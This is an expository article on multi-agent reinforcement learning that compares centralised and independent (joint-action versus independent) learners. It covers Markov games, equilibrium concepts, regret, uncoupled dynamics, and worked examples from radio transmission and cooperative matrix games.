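# Centralised and independent learners in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what each assumes about seeing other agents' actions

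## Markov games and the two kinds of learner

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have applied it to Go, poker, video games, robotics, self-driving cars and communication networks. Learning is harder than it is for a single agent because each agent's results depend on what the others do, and the others are usually learning too.

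Two radio transmitters, A and B, share a frequency band. In each time slot, each sends at low or high power. If both use low power, both get a decent amount of data through. If one uses high power and the other low, the strong signal drowns out most of the weak one. If both use high power, nothing gets through. So when A tries high power, the result also depends on B's choice.

A centralised learner receives all the agents' actions and the rewards and states that follow. An independent learner receives only the state, its own action and its own reward. The other agents' actions affect the states and rewards it receives, but it cannot see those actions.

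### The model

Nearly all the theory uses one model, the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Michael Littman took it up for reinforcement learning in 1994. Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, use a version that runs in episodes and has these parts:

- $N$ agents, and a horizon $H$, which is the number of steps in an episode.
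- A finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$. For the transmitters, a state could be the number of packets waiting at each one.
- A finite action set $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each agent $i$. The list of everyone's choices at one step, $a = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$, is the joint action.
- A reward function $r^i_h(s,a)$ for each agent, where $h$ is the step.
- A transition function $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$.

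At each step, all agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent then privately receives its own reward, and the environment moves to the next state. Rewards and transitions depend on the joint action of all agents, whereas in a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent model, they depend on one agent's action. With one state and one step, a Markov game is an ordinary one-shot game.

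Every agent here sees the full state, but an independent learner does not see the other agents' actions or rewards. Games in which each agent sees only part of the state are a different and harder subject.

Other work, including *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019), lets play go on forever and multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The two versions behave alike for most purposes, but not all.

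A policy $\pi^i$ gives, for each step and state, a probability for each of agent $i$'s own actions. The joint policy $\pi$ collects everyone's policies. The value function is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect from step $h$ onwards, starting in state $s$, when everybody follows $\pi$:

$$V^{i,\pi}_h(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r^i_{h'}(s_{h'},a_{h'})\;\middle|\;s_h=s\right]$$

The Q-function $Q^{i,\pi}_h(s,a)$ is agent $i$'s value in state $s$ at step $h$ when the joint action at that step is $a$. This value depends on the joint policy $\pi$, not just on agent $i$'s own policy $\pi^i$, so agent $i$'s best policy is defined only once the other agents' policies are specified.

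Once B's policy is fixed, A does face an ordinary single-agent problem, the induced decision problem. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, define it by averaging over the other players' choices (they work with costs, which are rewards with the sign turned round). Writing $-i$ for everyone except agent $i$:

$$\bar r^{\,i}(s,a^i)=\mathbb{E}_{a^{-i}\sim\pi^{-i}}\left[r^i(s,(a^i,a^{-i}))\right],\qquad \bar P^{\,i}(s'\mid s,a^i)=\mathbb{E}_{a^{-i}\sim\pi^{-i}}\left[P(s'\mid s,(a^i,a^{-i}))\right]$$

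This numerical example sets aside the packet queues and gives the transmitters the payoffs of Hawk-Dove, a small game that Mao and Başar use as an illustration. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B low | B high |
|---|---|---|
| **A low** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A high** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B uses high power with probability $q$. Then A earns $4-3q$ on average from low power and $5-5q$ from high power. At $q=0.2$ these averages are 3.4 and 4.0, so A should use high power. At $q=0.8$ they are 1.6 and 1.0, so A should use low power. Only B's policy differs between the two cases; the physics of the radio band is the same. If B is learning, $q$ changes while A is still estimating its averages, which is the non-stationarity common in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

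### Two learning rules

Most of the algorithms in this literature descend from one of two single-agent methods.

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated long-run value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in state $s'$, the agent changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

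The bracket is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards it. If the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 5, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the bracket is 5.5 and the new entry is 2.35. In a finite single-agent problem, the table converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof needs rewards and transitions to depend only on the current state and the agent's action, in a way that stays the same over time, and this condition fails when another agent in the environment is also learning.

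Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, say), and after each episode the simplest such method, REINFORCE, applies

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the episode and $\eta$ is a step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and $R$ scales the push, so that over many episodes the actions that go with high totals gain probability at the expense of the rest. Since a single episode's total is a very noisy measure of how good any one action was, many methods put a learned value estimate, a "critic", in its place.

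Neither rule has a term for other agents. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, study two opponents who each run the REINFORCE update on their own states, actions and rewards, without ever finding out what the other did.

### Two records of experience

The practical difference between the two kinds of learner comes down to what goes into the data. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, wrote it down for games without states, as the pair (joint action, reward) against the pair (own action, reward). With states added, and with two time slots in which A happens to use high power from the same state $s$, the records look like this:

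| | With all actions visible | With only A's own |
|---|---|---|
| One step | (state, joint action, reward, next state) | (state, own action, own reward, next state) |
| First slot | ($s$, (high, low), 5, $s'$) | ($s$, high, 5, $s'$) |
| Second slot | ($s$, (high, high), 0, $s''$) | ($s$, high, 0, $s''$) |

The right-hand record is the left-hand one with B's action removed, and B's action can't be recovered from the right-hand record alone. There, A took the same action in the same state and received a reward of 5 once and 0 once, and A can only treat the difference as chance.

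Feed the right-hand record into Q-learning, with the maximum running over A's own actions, and the result is independent Q-learning. In the one-state radio game, A's entry for high power drifts towards $5-5q$ and has to drift again whenever $q$ changes. Feed in the left-hand record and A keeps four entries, which settle at 4, 1, 5 and 0 however B behaves. That table does not go stale, but it does not tell A what to do either, because A still has to guess what B will pick. (With many states even the joint entries can shift, since they include future rewards, and these depend on how everyone plays later.)

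The joint table also grows quickly with the number of agents. Two transmitters with two power levels each have 4 joint actions in every state, and twenty have 1,048,576. An independent learner among the twenty still keeps 2 entries per state.

### What a learner can aim at

The right goal depends on how the agents' rewards relate to each other. If a network operator gives both transmitters a reward equal to the total data delivered, the game is common-reward, meaning all agents have the same reward function. If B is a jammer that gains exactly what A loses, the game is zero-sum. If A and B belong to rival firms and each is rewarded only for its own throughput, as in the payoff table above, the game is general-sum, meaning there is no restriction on how the rewards relate.

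Common-reward games suit a centralised learner best. Zhang and colleagues point out that if all the agents act as one decision maker, the problem becomes a single-agent one, and plain Q-learning over joint actions is enough. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that in a general-sum game, there may be no sensible way to combine all the agents' rewards into the single number this approach needs.

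Elsewhere the usual target is an equilibrium. A policy is a best response if no other policy would earn its agent more while the others keep theirs. A **Nash equilibrium** is a joint policy $\pi$ in which the agents randomise independently and every one of them is playing a best response:

$$V^{i,(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}_1(s_1)\ \ge\ V^{i,(\mu^i,\pi^{-i})}_1(s_1)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \mu^i$$

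The radio game has three equilibria, two of which are (low, high) and (high, low). In the third, each transmitter chooses low or high power with equal probability and receives 2.5 on average. Both transmitters would receive 4 at (low, low), but that is not an equilibrium because either could switch to high power and get 5.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium has the same value, and each player can secure it whatever the other does. General-sum games can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in general, which means that nobody has an efficient method that works for all games, and few expect one.

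For that reason, much of the theory uses a weaker solution concept, the **coarse correlated equilibrium** (CCE). A referee draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution, and each agent must decide before the draw whether to go along with it or commit to a policy of its own. The distribution is a CCE if no agent does better by committing. Mao and Başar's example puts probability 1/3 on each of (low, low), (low, high) and (high, low), so each transmitter averages 10/3, about 3.33. If A commits to low power, B is still low two thirds of the time and A averages 3. If A commits to high power, it averages 10/3, so it gains nothing. Both transmitters do better than at the random Nash equilibrium because the distribution never lands on (high, high), but they need a common source of randomness to play it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, and an efficient algorithm can always find a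 CCE of a one-shot game.

**Regret** needs no equilibrium at all. It compares what a learner earned over $K$ episodes with what the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned against the same sequence of opponents' policies:

$$\text{Regret}^i(K)=\max_{\mu^i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_1^{i,(\mu^i,\pi^{-i}_k)}(s_1)-V_1^{i,\pi_k}(s_1)\right]$$

Suppose that over 100 slots B used low power 80 times and high power 20 times. Always using high power would have earned A 400, and always using low power 340. If A earned 350, its regret is 50, or half a point per slot. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per slot shrinks to zero over time. The benchmark is a little artificial because it keeps B's choices fixed, whereas a B that was also learning would have responded if A had acted differently.

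Regret matters here because of an old result about one-shot games played repeatedly. The frequencies with which joint actions come up form a distribution, and each player's average regret is the most that player could have gained by always playing one action against it. So if every player's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies approach a CCE, without any player needing to see another's actions. This is the best theoretical argument for independent learning, but it does not extend directly to Markov games, as Yorulmaz and colleagues explain. A player who deviates in a Markov game also changes which states come up later, and the size of that effect depends on the other players' policies, which are unseen and changing.

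Zhang and colleagues report a long-running objection to equilibrium as the goal. Critics argue that real agents lack the unlimited ability to reason about one another that the theory of Nash equilibrium assumes, and that it makes more sense to design a good learner for a given class of opponents.

### Where the names come from

Tan (1993) made this comparison before the current terms were in use. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid. In the hardest version, a catch needed two hunters, each in the prey's cell or next to it. Independent hunters learned to head straight for a prey, which failed whenever they picked different ones. The problem, Tan wrote, was that "they ignore each other". Hunters that could also sense their partner's position learned more slowly at first but ended up clearly better.

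Tan called his other hunters "cooperative", and they shared sensations, whole episodes or learned policies. His distinction differs slightly from the modern one between independent and centralised learners, because a partner's position is part of the state and none of his hunters kept a value for each joint action.

Claus and Boutilier supplied the terms still used for the two kinds of learner and ran experiments on small repeated games. An independent learner applies Q-learning and ignores other agents. A joint-action learner observes every agent's actions and learns a value for each joint action. Later theory used this distinction to classify algorithms. Daskalakis and colleagues, crediting Zhang and colleagues, sort them into "centralized/coordinated" and "independent/decoupled".

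"Centralised" means more than seeing other agents' actions, though. A joint-action learner sees every agent's actions but chooses only its own. The central controller in Zhang and colleagues' survey collects all the agents' actions, rewards and observations, and may also design all their policies. The two also choose actions differently. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), which revisits Tan's hunting task, describes textbook central Q-learning as one table for the whole team, from which the team plays the best joint action. A joint-action learner instead weights its joint values by what it believes its partner will do.

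Independent learning has even more names. Mao and Başar list individual, decentralised and agnostic learning as names for the same setting. Yorulmaz and colleagues use "radically uncoupled" for a strict form of it, in which the players do not even share random bits.

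## What each kind of learner is assumed to see

Agents may or may not share random bits. A method can also let each agent see the others' actions, rewards or policies, and it can put several agents under one controller. Papers combine these assumptions freely, so two methods called "decentralised" may rely on quite different ones.

### Levels of access

In the radio example, an independent learner in A's place gets the state, its own action and its own reward. Yorulmaz and colleagues call this partial feedback. They also study full feedback, in which A receives, after every episode, the exact Q-value of each of its own actions in every state against B's current policy, including actions it never tried. Computing those values requires knowing the game and B's policy, so outside a simulator full feedback is mostly useful for proofs. A doesn't see B's actions under either kind of feedback, and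 both count as radically uncoupled.

*Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) gives agents even less information. It studies large populations in which the others affect each agent only through their overall distribution. Agents have no access to the others' actions, policies or data, and no simulator to query. In the most restricted version, each agent sees only its own local part of the state.

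One level up, A sees B's actions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, call such a game informed, and call it unknown if the learner cannot see its opponents' actions. "Unknown" refers only to what the learner observes during play, since in both cases it starts without knowing the transition function. A can record B's actions, so it can count how often each joint action leads to each next state and how often B picks each action in each state. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner works at this level.

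An agent that sees another agent's actions may still not know its rewards. This matters for methods that compute an equilibrium during learning, because an equilibrium depends on every agent's payoffs. In the standard example, Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning (2003), each agent keeps a Q-table for every player and updates the tables using the rewards it observes the players receive. Agents can work out each other's rewards from their own in a two-player zero-sum game, where one reward is the negative of the other, and in a common-reward game, where all rewards are the same. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) makes an intermediate assumption, in which every agent observes the full state and the joint action but only its own reward. The agents exchange information with their neighbours over a communication network, which lets them pursue the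 team's average reward.

From B's actions, A learns only what B did in the states that came up, not what B would have done in other states or after a different history. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) therefore studies a setting in which the opponent reveals its whole policy at the end of each episode. A can then work out how well any of its own policies would have done against B, not only the one it played. With this information, regret can grow slowly when it would otherwise be exponential in the length of the episode.

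Shared random bits let agents correlate their choices, as the transmitters must to play the radio game's coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, compare two algorithms that rely on such bits. In V-learning, agents learn without shared randomness and use it only afterwards, when they all draw the same point in the learning history and each plays the policy it stored at that point. SPoCMAR also needs shared random bits during learning. Neither algorithm needs to observe other agents' actions, so assuming shared bits does not imply assuming that agents see each other's actions.

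In the most centralised setting, one procedure runs every agent, so it has access to all their actions, rewards and policies. It can also give the agents random bits and control what they try next.

### Seeing and controlling

Tian and colleagues separate the assumption that a learner sees all the actions from the assumption that it controls all the agents. In their offline or self-play setting, the designer controls all players and counts the episodes needed to find good policies, which suits training in a simulator. In their online setting, the designer controls one player and measures its regret during play against opponents that may do anything. Actions can be visible or hidden in either setting.

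Control helps because it rules out an opponent that chooses its policies to mislead A. Tian and colleagues explain that this is why self-play papers, where one designer writes both players' algorithms, can bound a form of regret that is out of reach online. Foster and colleagues apply the same idea to independent learners by asking only that each agent do well against others running the same algorithm. This is control in the sense that someone prescribes every agent's algorithm, but the agents share no data. Even so, some of Foster and colleagues' hardness results hold even when a single algorithm controls all the players.

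Controlling which actions the agents try can also help by itself. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) describes a game in which two agents each choose X or Y. Both receive 12 at (X, X) and 2 at (Y, Y). If they differ, the agent on Y receives 6 and the agent on X receives 0. When both choose at random, X averages 6 and Y averages 4, so independent learners should drift towards X and the best outcome. But suppose they play four times and each tries X twice and Y twice, in line with its policy, but by chance they never match. Each agent has then received 0 for X and 6 for Y, so both move towards Y.

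Corrado and Hanna's remedy is a central sampler that tracks which joint actions the data lacks and makes the agents play those more often. The agents then update their policies separately, as before. With policies held fixed, the sampler needed 30 to 50 per cent fewer samples to reduce sampling error by the same amount, and in training it raised the probability of reaching an optimal joint policy by 10 to 20 per cent. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the sampler may not scale.

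The main families of method line up as follows.

| Family | What a learner uses beyond the state, its own actions and its own rewards | Whom the designer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Nothing | One agent, or each separately |
| Independent policy gradient (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Nothing, but the players agree on roles beforehand | Both players, separately |
| Online learning in unknown games (Tian and colleagues) | Nothing | One player |
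| V-learning | Shared random bits, after learning | All agents, separately |
| SPoCMAR | Shared random bits, during learning and after | All agents, separately |
| Joint-action learners | Others' actions | One agent, or each separately |
| Networked agents | Others' actions, messages from neighbours | All agents, separately |
| Nash Q-learning | Others' actions and rewards | Each agent separately |
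| Revealed-policy methods (Liu and colleagues) | Others' actions, and their policies after each episode | One player |
| Central Q-learning | Everything | All agents, together |

### What hidden actions do to the learning problem

In the induced decision problem, A's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over B's choices. A's record is a sample from these averages, so A can estimate only the averages from it.

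Give the radio band two states, clear and congested, and suppose that these are the probabilities that a clear band is congested in the next slot:

| | B low | B high |
|---|---|---|
| **A low** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **A high** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If B uses high power with probability $q$, the band becomes congested with probability $0.1+0.4q$ after A uses low power and $0.3+0.6q$ after A uses high power. When $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first probability rises from 0.18 to 0.42 and the second from 0.42 to 0.78. Using high power instead of low power then adds 36 percentage points to A's risk of congestion, up from 24, so A may well benefit from changing its policy if it takes future slots into account.

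This is non-stationarity, and pooling more data does not fix it. If B changes $q$ from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through A's data, A's averages over all the data are 0.30 and 0.60. These are correct for $q=0.5$, which B never played.

Even if B's policy stays fixed, A cannot work out the table. Imagine a second band in which congestion follows low power with probability 0.18 and high power with probability 0.42, whatever B does. Suppose also that A's reward in the clear state doesn't depend on B's action, so it reveals nothing about what B did. While B stays at $q=0.2$, the two bands generate data with the same distribution for A, so more episodes would not help A tell them apart. If B then changes its policy, the bands behave very differently. Tian and colleagues state more generally that a learner who can't see the opponents' actions cannot learn the transition function, even from infinitely many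 episodes. They conclude that "explore-then-commit" methods, which spend the early episodes estimating the game and then fix the best policy they found, cannot reach low regret here. The estimates depend on how the opponent played in those early episodes, and the opponent may since have changed its policy.

An agent's reward can still reveal what the other agent did. In the radio game, A gets 5 from high power only if B used low power. If A knew the payoff table in advance, it could work out B's action from its own reward in every slot. An independent learner does not start with the table, and if rewards are noisy, even a learner that knew the table could only guess.

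The averaging also assumes that B's choice depends only on the current state. If B responds to what A did three slots ago, the next state depends on more than the current state and A's action, so A's problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process, even if B's policy never changes. Liu and colleagues build their hard cases with an opponent whose fixed policy depends on the history, which makes a fully visible game behave like one with a partly hidden state.

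Naive learning works if the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on the present state. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that when every agent keeps such a stationary policy, single-agent value estimates converge under mild conditions, even if agents see only part of the state. They call the limits "subjective" value functions because an agent learns them by assuming, perhaps wrongly, that it is the only agent.

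### A formal protocol for independence

Daskalakis and colleagues define exactly what independent learners may do in a two-player zero-sum game. In each episode, the players separately propose policies, the two policies run in the game, and each player sees the states, its own actions and the rewards. A pair of algorithms is an "independent distributed protocol" if the players learn about the game only in this way and each uses only private storage that holds a constant number of past trajectories and parameter vectors.

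The storage limit is meant to stop learners from working out each other's actions through a schedule agreed in advance. Suppose that A and B agree before play that both will use low power for the first thousand slots, that A will use low and B high for the next thousand, and so on through all four combinations. Each then knows the other's action from the slot number, so each can fill in the whole joint table in its own memory, solve the game privately, and arrive at a policy that fits the other's. This is effectively a centralised method, although formally neither learner has observed the other's actions. Daskalakis and colleagues admit that it is hard to make the restriction precise.

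The policy gradient method of Daskalakis and colleagues satisfies both conditions, but it needs one small agreement beforehand, on which player will learn with a much smaller step size. Without that difference, two gradient learners can cycle. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, *strong independence*, which forbids any prior agreement on roles, including different step sizes and exploration rates. Their method doesn't meet this condition, and they left guarantees for strongly independent learners as an open problem. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite later work on zero-sum games that includes radically uncoupled algorithms with proofs.

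### Uncoupled dynamics in game theory

Game theorists had drawn similar lines earlier, for games without states. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. In symbols, player $i$'s strategy changes according to

$$\dot x^i=F^i(x;u^i)$$

where $x$ lists everyone's current strategies and $u^i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function. A player may react to everything that the others do, but has no direct knowledge of why they do it. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled process of this kind is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in families of games that have only one.

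One of their proofs uses a game with three players, each with two actions, in which each player wants to mismatch the next one round the circle. At the only equilibrium, everybody plays each action half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability of playing one action moves to, say, 0.52, because player 1's mixture is what keeps player 3 indifferent between its actions. The other two players stay at 0.5. Player 1 must be at rest at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must move player 1 the same way in both games, and player 1 must also be at rest at 0.52 in the original game. The same is true of every value near 0.5. Player 1 therefore has no tendency to correct its own small errors, and by symmetry neither do the other two. This means the matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium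 has only zeros on its diagonal. A stable equilibrium needs that diagonal to have a negative sum, so this one is not stable.

Uncoupled processes can reach Nash equilibrium in some special families of games, such as zero-sum and potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest this is because a player's own payoff function in those games already gives some information about the other player's. They also note that uncoupled processes can reach correlated equilibria, and half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the process that leads to it.

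The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that react only to current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, later found that random experimentation and memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium in which no player randomises, wherever one exists. Adding internal state to the rules helps in some games but not in others, according to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023).

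*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) also drops the assumption that a player sees its opponent's actions, and calls the resulting kind of learning radically uncoupled. The player does not even need to know that it has an opponent. It has a set of mixed strategies, each a probability distribution over its actions, and uses one of them for a long period. At rare random times during that period, it instead picks an action uniformly at random. At the end, it compares its average payoff from the strategy with its average payoff from each action in those random trials. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new strategy at random, and any strategy in the set may be chosen. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

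Foster and Young proved that, with suitable settings, two such players will be close to a Nash equilibrium at any sufficiently late time with high probability, in any finite two-person game. Each player keeps the same mixed strategy for a whole period of play, which deals with non-stationarity because the other player's problem stays fixed while it estimates its payoffs. But the players search blindly, and the number of possible strategies grows quickly. If probabilities are set in whole percentage points, there are 101 strategies for two actions but more than four trillion for ten. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players approach equilibrium quickly enough to be useful.

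Later authors settled on "uncoupled" and "completely uncoupled" for the two conditions, with "radically uncoupled" as a synonym for the stricter one. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) sets them side by side: an uncoupled player knows its own payoff function and the history of everyone's play, while a completely uncoupled player has only its own past actions and the payoffs it received. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) writes the stricter condition as a formula, in which player $i$'s probabilities at time $t$ are a function of nothing but its own earlier actions $a^i$ and payoffs $r^i$:

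$$p^i_t=F^i\left(a^i_1,r^i_1,\dots,a^i_{t-1},r^i_{t-1}\right)$$

In these terms, an independent Q-learner is completely uncoupled. A joint-action learner is uncoupled, because it sees the others' actions but not their rewards. Nash Q-learning is neither. These labels fit only approximately, because a reinforcement learner usually has to discover its own payoffs, and Yorulmaz and colleagues' strict use of "radically uncoupled" also forbids shared random bits. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) adds that an uncoupled rule must not depend on how the others learn. Two players who agree in advance on who learns slowly would arguably break this condition.

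### Where the labels clash

Deep reinforcement learning uses these terms much more loosely. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the policy gradient method PPO, trains each agent's policy using a critic that receives information from all the agents. Murphy classifies it as centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents use pooled information while they learn and only their own observations when they act. Corrado and Hanna count it as an independent algorithm, arguing that its critic takes in the agents' joint observations but not their joint actions. Their classification is reasonable if the test is whether the training data include other agents' actions, and Murphy's is reasonable if the test is whether training pools any information at all.

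*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the idea of centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) "quite vague" and uses a wide definition, under which a method is centralised if any information or coordination is available during learning but not during execution. Some methods are still hard to classify, such as those whose agents coordinate on a set of random seeds.

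The meaning of "fully decentralised" has also changed. The 2018 paper on networked agents used the term for agents that all see the joint action. A year later, the survey by Zhang and colleagues put networked agents in a separate class and used "fully decentralised" only for agents that exchange no information explicitly, with independent learning as a special case.

Shared network weights cause the most confusion. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in two ways. In what they call centralised training, all the agents share one Q-network, and every agent's experience updates it. Each agent still feeds in only its own observation and chooses only its own action, so the network never receives a joint action. In what they call decentralised training, or independent Q-learning, each agent has a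 separate network. Under Claus and Boutilier's distinction, agents trained either way would be independent learners.

Other papers, including *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), agree with Gross and colleagues that sharing weights is a form of centralised training. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives the practical reason that agents learning online and separately have no way to keep a common network up to date. It also notes that independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent runs PPO on its own data, can use shared weights despite its name.

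## One small game learned with and without the partner's actions

Claus and Boutilier tested how much seeing a partner's actions helps a learner. They used simple games with one state and two agents that receive the same reward, so neither agent has to plan ahead or outwit an opponent. The independent learner and the joint-action learner differ only in whether they see what the partner did.

### Two updates and a way to choose

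Agents A and B play the same game round after round. An independent A knows its own action $a$ and the reward $r$, and changes one entry in a table that has one entry per action:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha\,r$$

This is Q-learning without the term for the next state. A joint-action learner also sees B's action $b$ and keeps an entry for every pair:

$$Q(a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a,b)+\alpha\,r$$

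But A controls only its own half of the pair, so it has to turn the joint table into a value for each of its own actions. It keeps a count $C(b)$ of how often B has played each action and treats the relative frequencies as the probabilities of B's next move. Game theorists call this way of forming beliefs fictitious play. A then averages its joint values over those beliefs:

$$\Pr(b)=\frac{C(b)}{\sum_{b'}C(b')},\qquad EV(a)=\sum_{b}\Pr(b)\,Q(a,b)$$

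If B has played $b_0$ in six rounds out of ten, and $a_0$ earns 10 against $b_0$ and 0 against $b_1$, A values $a_0$ at 6. With several partners, A multiplies together its beliefs about each one, which assumes they choose independently.

Both kinds of learner then choose actions by Boltzmann exploration:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{V(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{V(a')/T}}$$

Here $V(a)$ is $Q(a)$ for an independent learner and $EV(a)$ for a joint-action learner. A higher temperature $T$ makes the choice more random. If two actions are worth 10 and 0, an agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at $T=10$ and almost always at $T=1$. Claus and Boutilier lowered the temperature during learning.

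### Three games

In the coordination game, the agents only need to choose matching actions. In this and later tables, A picks the row, B picks the column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 10 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 0 | 10 |

If both agents chose at random forever, each of an independent learner's entries would settle at 5, and the learner would have no reason to prefer either action. Boltzmann exploration breaks the tie. Once A happens to lean towards $a_0$, B earns more from $b_0$, and B's shift towards $b_0$ then makes $a_0$ better for A. Over 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly and ended at each of the two good outcomes about half the time. Joint-action learners were slightly ahead after any given number of rounds.

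The penalty game adds a safe option and a cost $k\le 0$ for mixing up the two good outcomes.

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| $a_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Early in learning, B chooses more or less at random. With $k=-100$, A then averages $(10+0-100)/3=-30$ from $a_0$, the same from $a_2$, and 0.67 from $a_1$. The safe action, $a_1$, looks far better, although it can never earn more than 2. Against a random partner, it looks best whenever $k$ is below $-8$. To prefer $a_0$ at $k=-100$, A would need to be about 84 per cent sure that B will choose $b_0$, if it thinks B's other two actions are equally likely. B is in the same position, so when either agent plays safe, the other has more reason to do the same. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ from 0 to $-100$ and found that the heavier the penalty, the less often joint-action learners reached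 an outcome worth 10. They report the same pattern for independent learners.

The climbing game has a single best outcome, worth 11, with heavy losses beside it.

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | A's average against a random B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| $a_1$ | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |

B's three actions earn an average of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 when A acts at random. Both agents therefore start out favouring their third actions, $a_2$ and $b_2$, which together earn 5. With A at $a_2$, B eventually learns that $b_1$ earns 6. With B at $b_1$, A then learns that $a_1$ earns 7. They stay at $(a_1,b_1)$ and never reach 11, because either agent would earn less by changing its action alone.

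The last step of this climb happens only if exploration decreases. Suppose both agents have reached $(a_1,b_1)$ but each still picks a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon=0.1$. A now averages 5.53 from $a_1$, because B sometimes picks $b_0$ and both receive −30. A averages 5.77 from $a_2$, so it goes back to $a_2$. $a_1$ looks better only once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.08.

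Claus and Boutilier argue, somewhat informally, that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, provided that learning rates shrink at the usual rate, agents keep trying every action, and their rate of exploration falls towards zero. The equilibrium need not be the best one. It may also take a very long time to reach, because agents take longer to notice a better option as they explore less.

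### Why the extra information helped so little

In the penalty game, a joint-action learner can have an entry close to 10 for $(a_0,b_0)$ in its table and still play $a_1$ forever. The information is lost when A averages the table over its beliefs. An independent learner's value for an action is already an average of this kind. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, write it as

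$$Q(a)=\sum_b \Pr(b\mid a)\,Q(a,b)$$

where $\Pr(b\mid a)$ is how often B plays $b$ when A plays $a$. The joint-action learner's $EV(a)$ differs only in using $\Pr(b)$, and the two probabilities are equal if B's choice does not depend on A's. Against a random B at $k=-100$, both learners therefore arrive at −30, 0.67 and −30. The joint-action learner has calculated the average explicitly, while the independent learner has simply experienced it.

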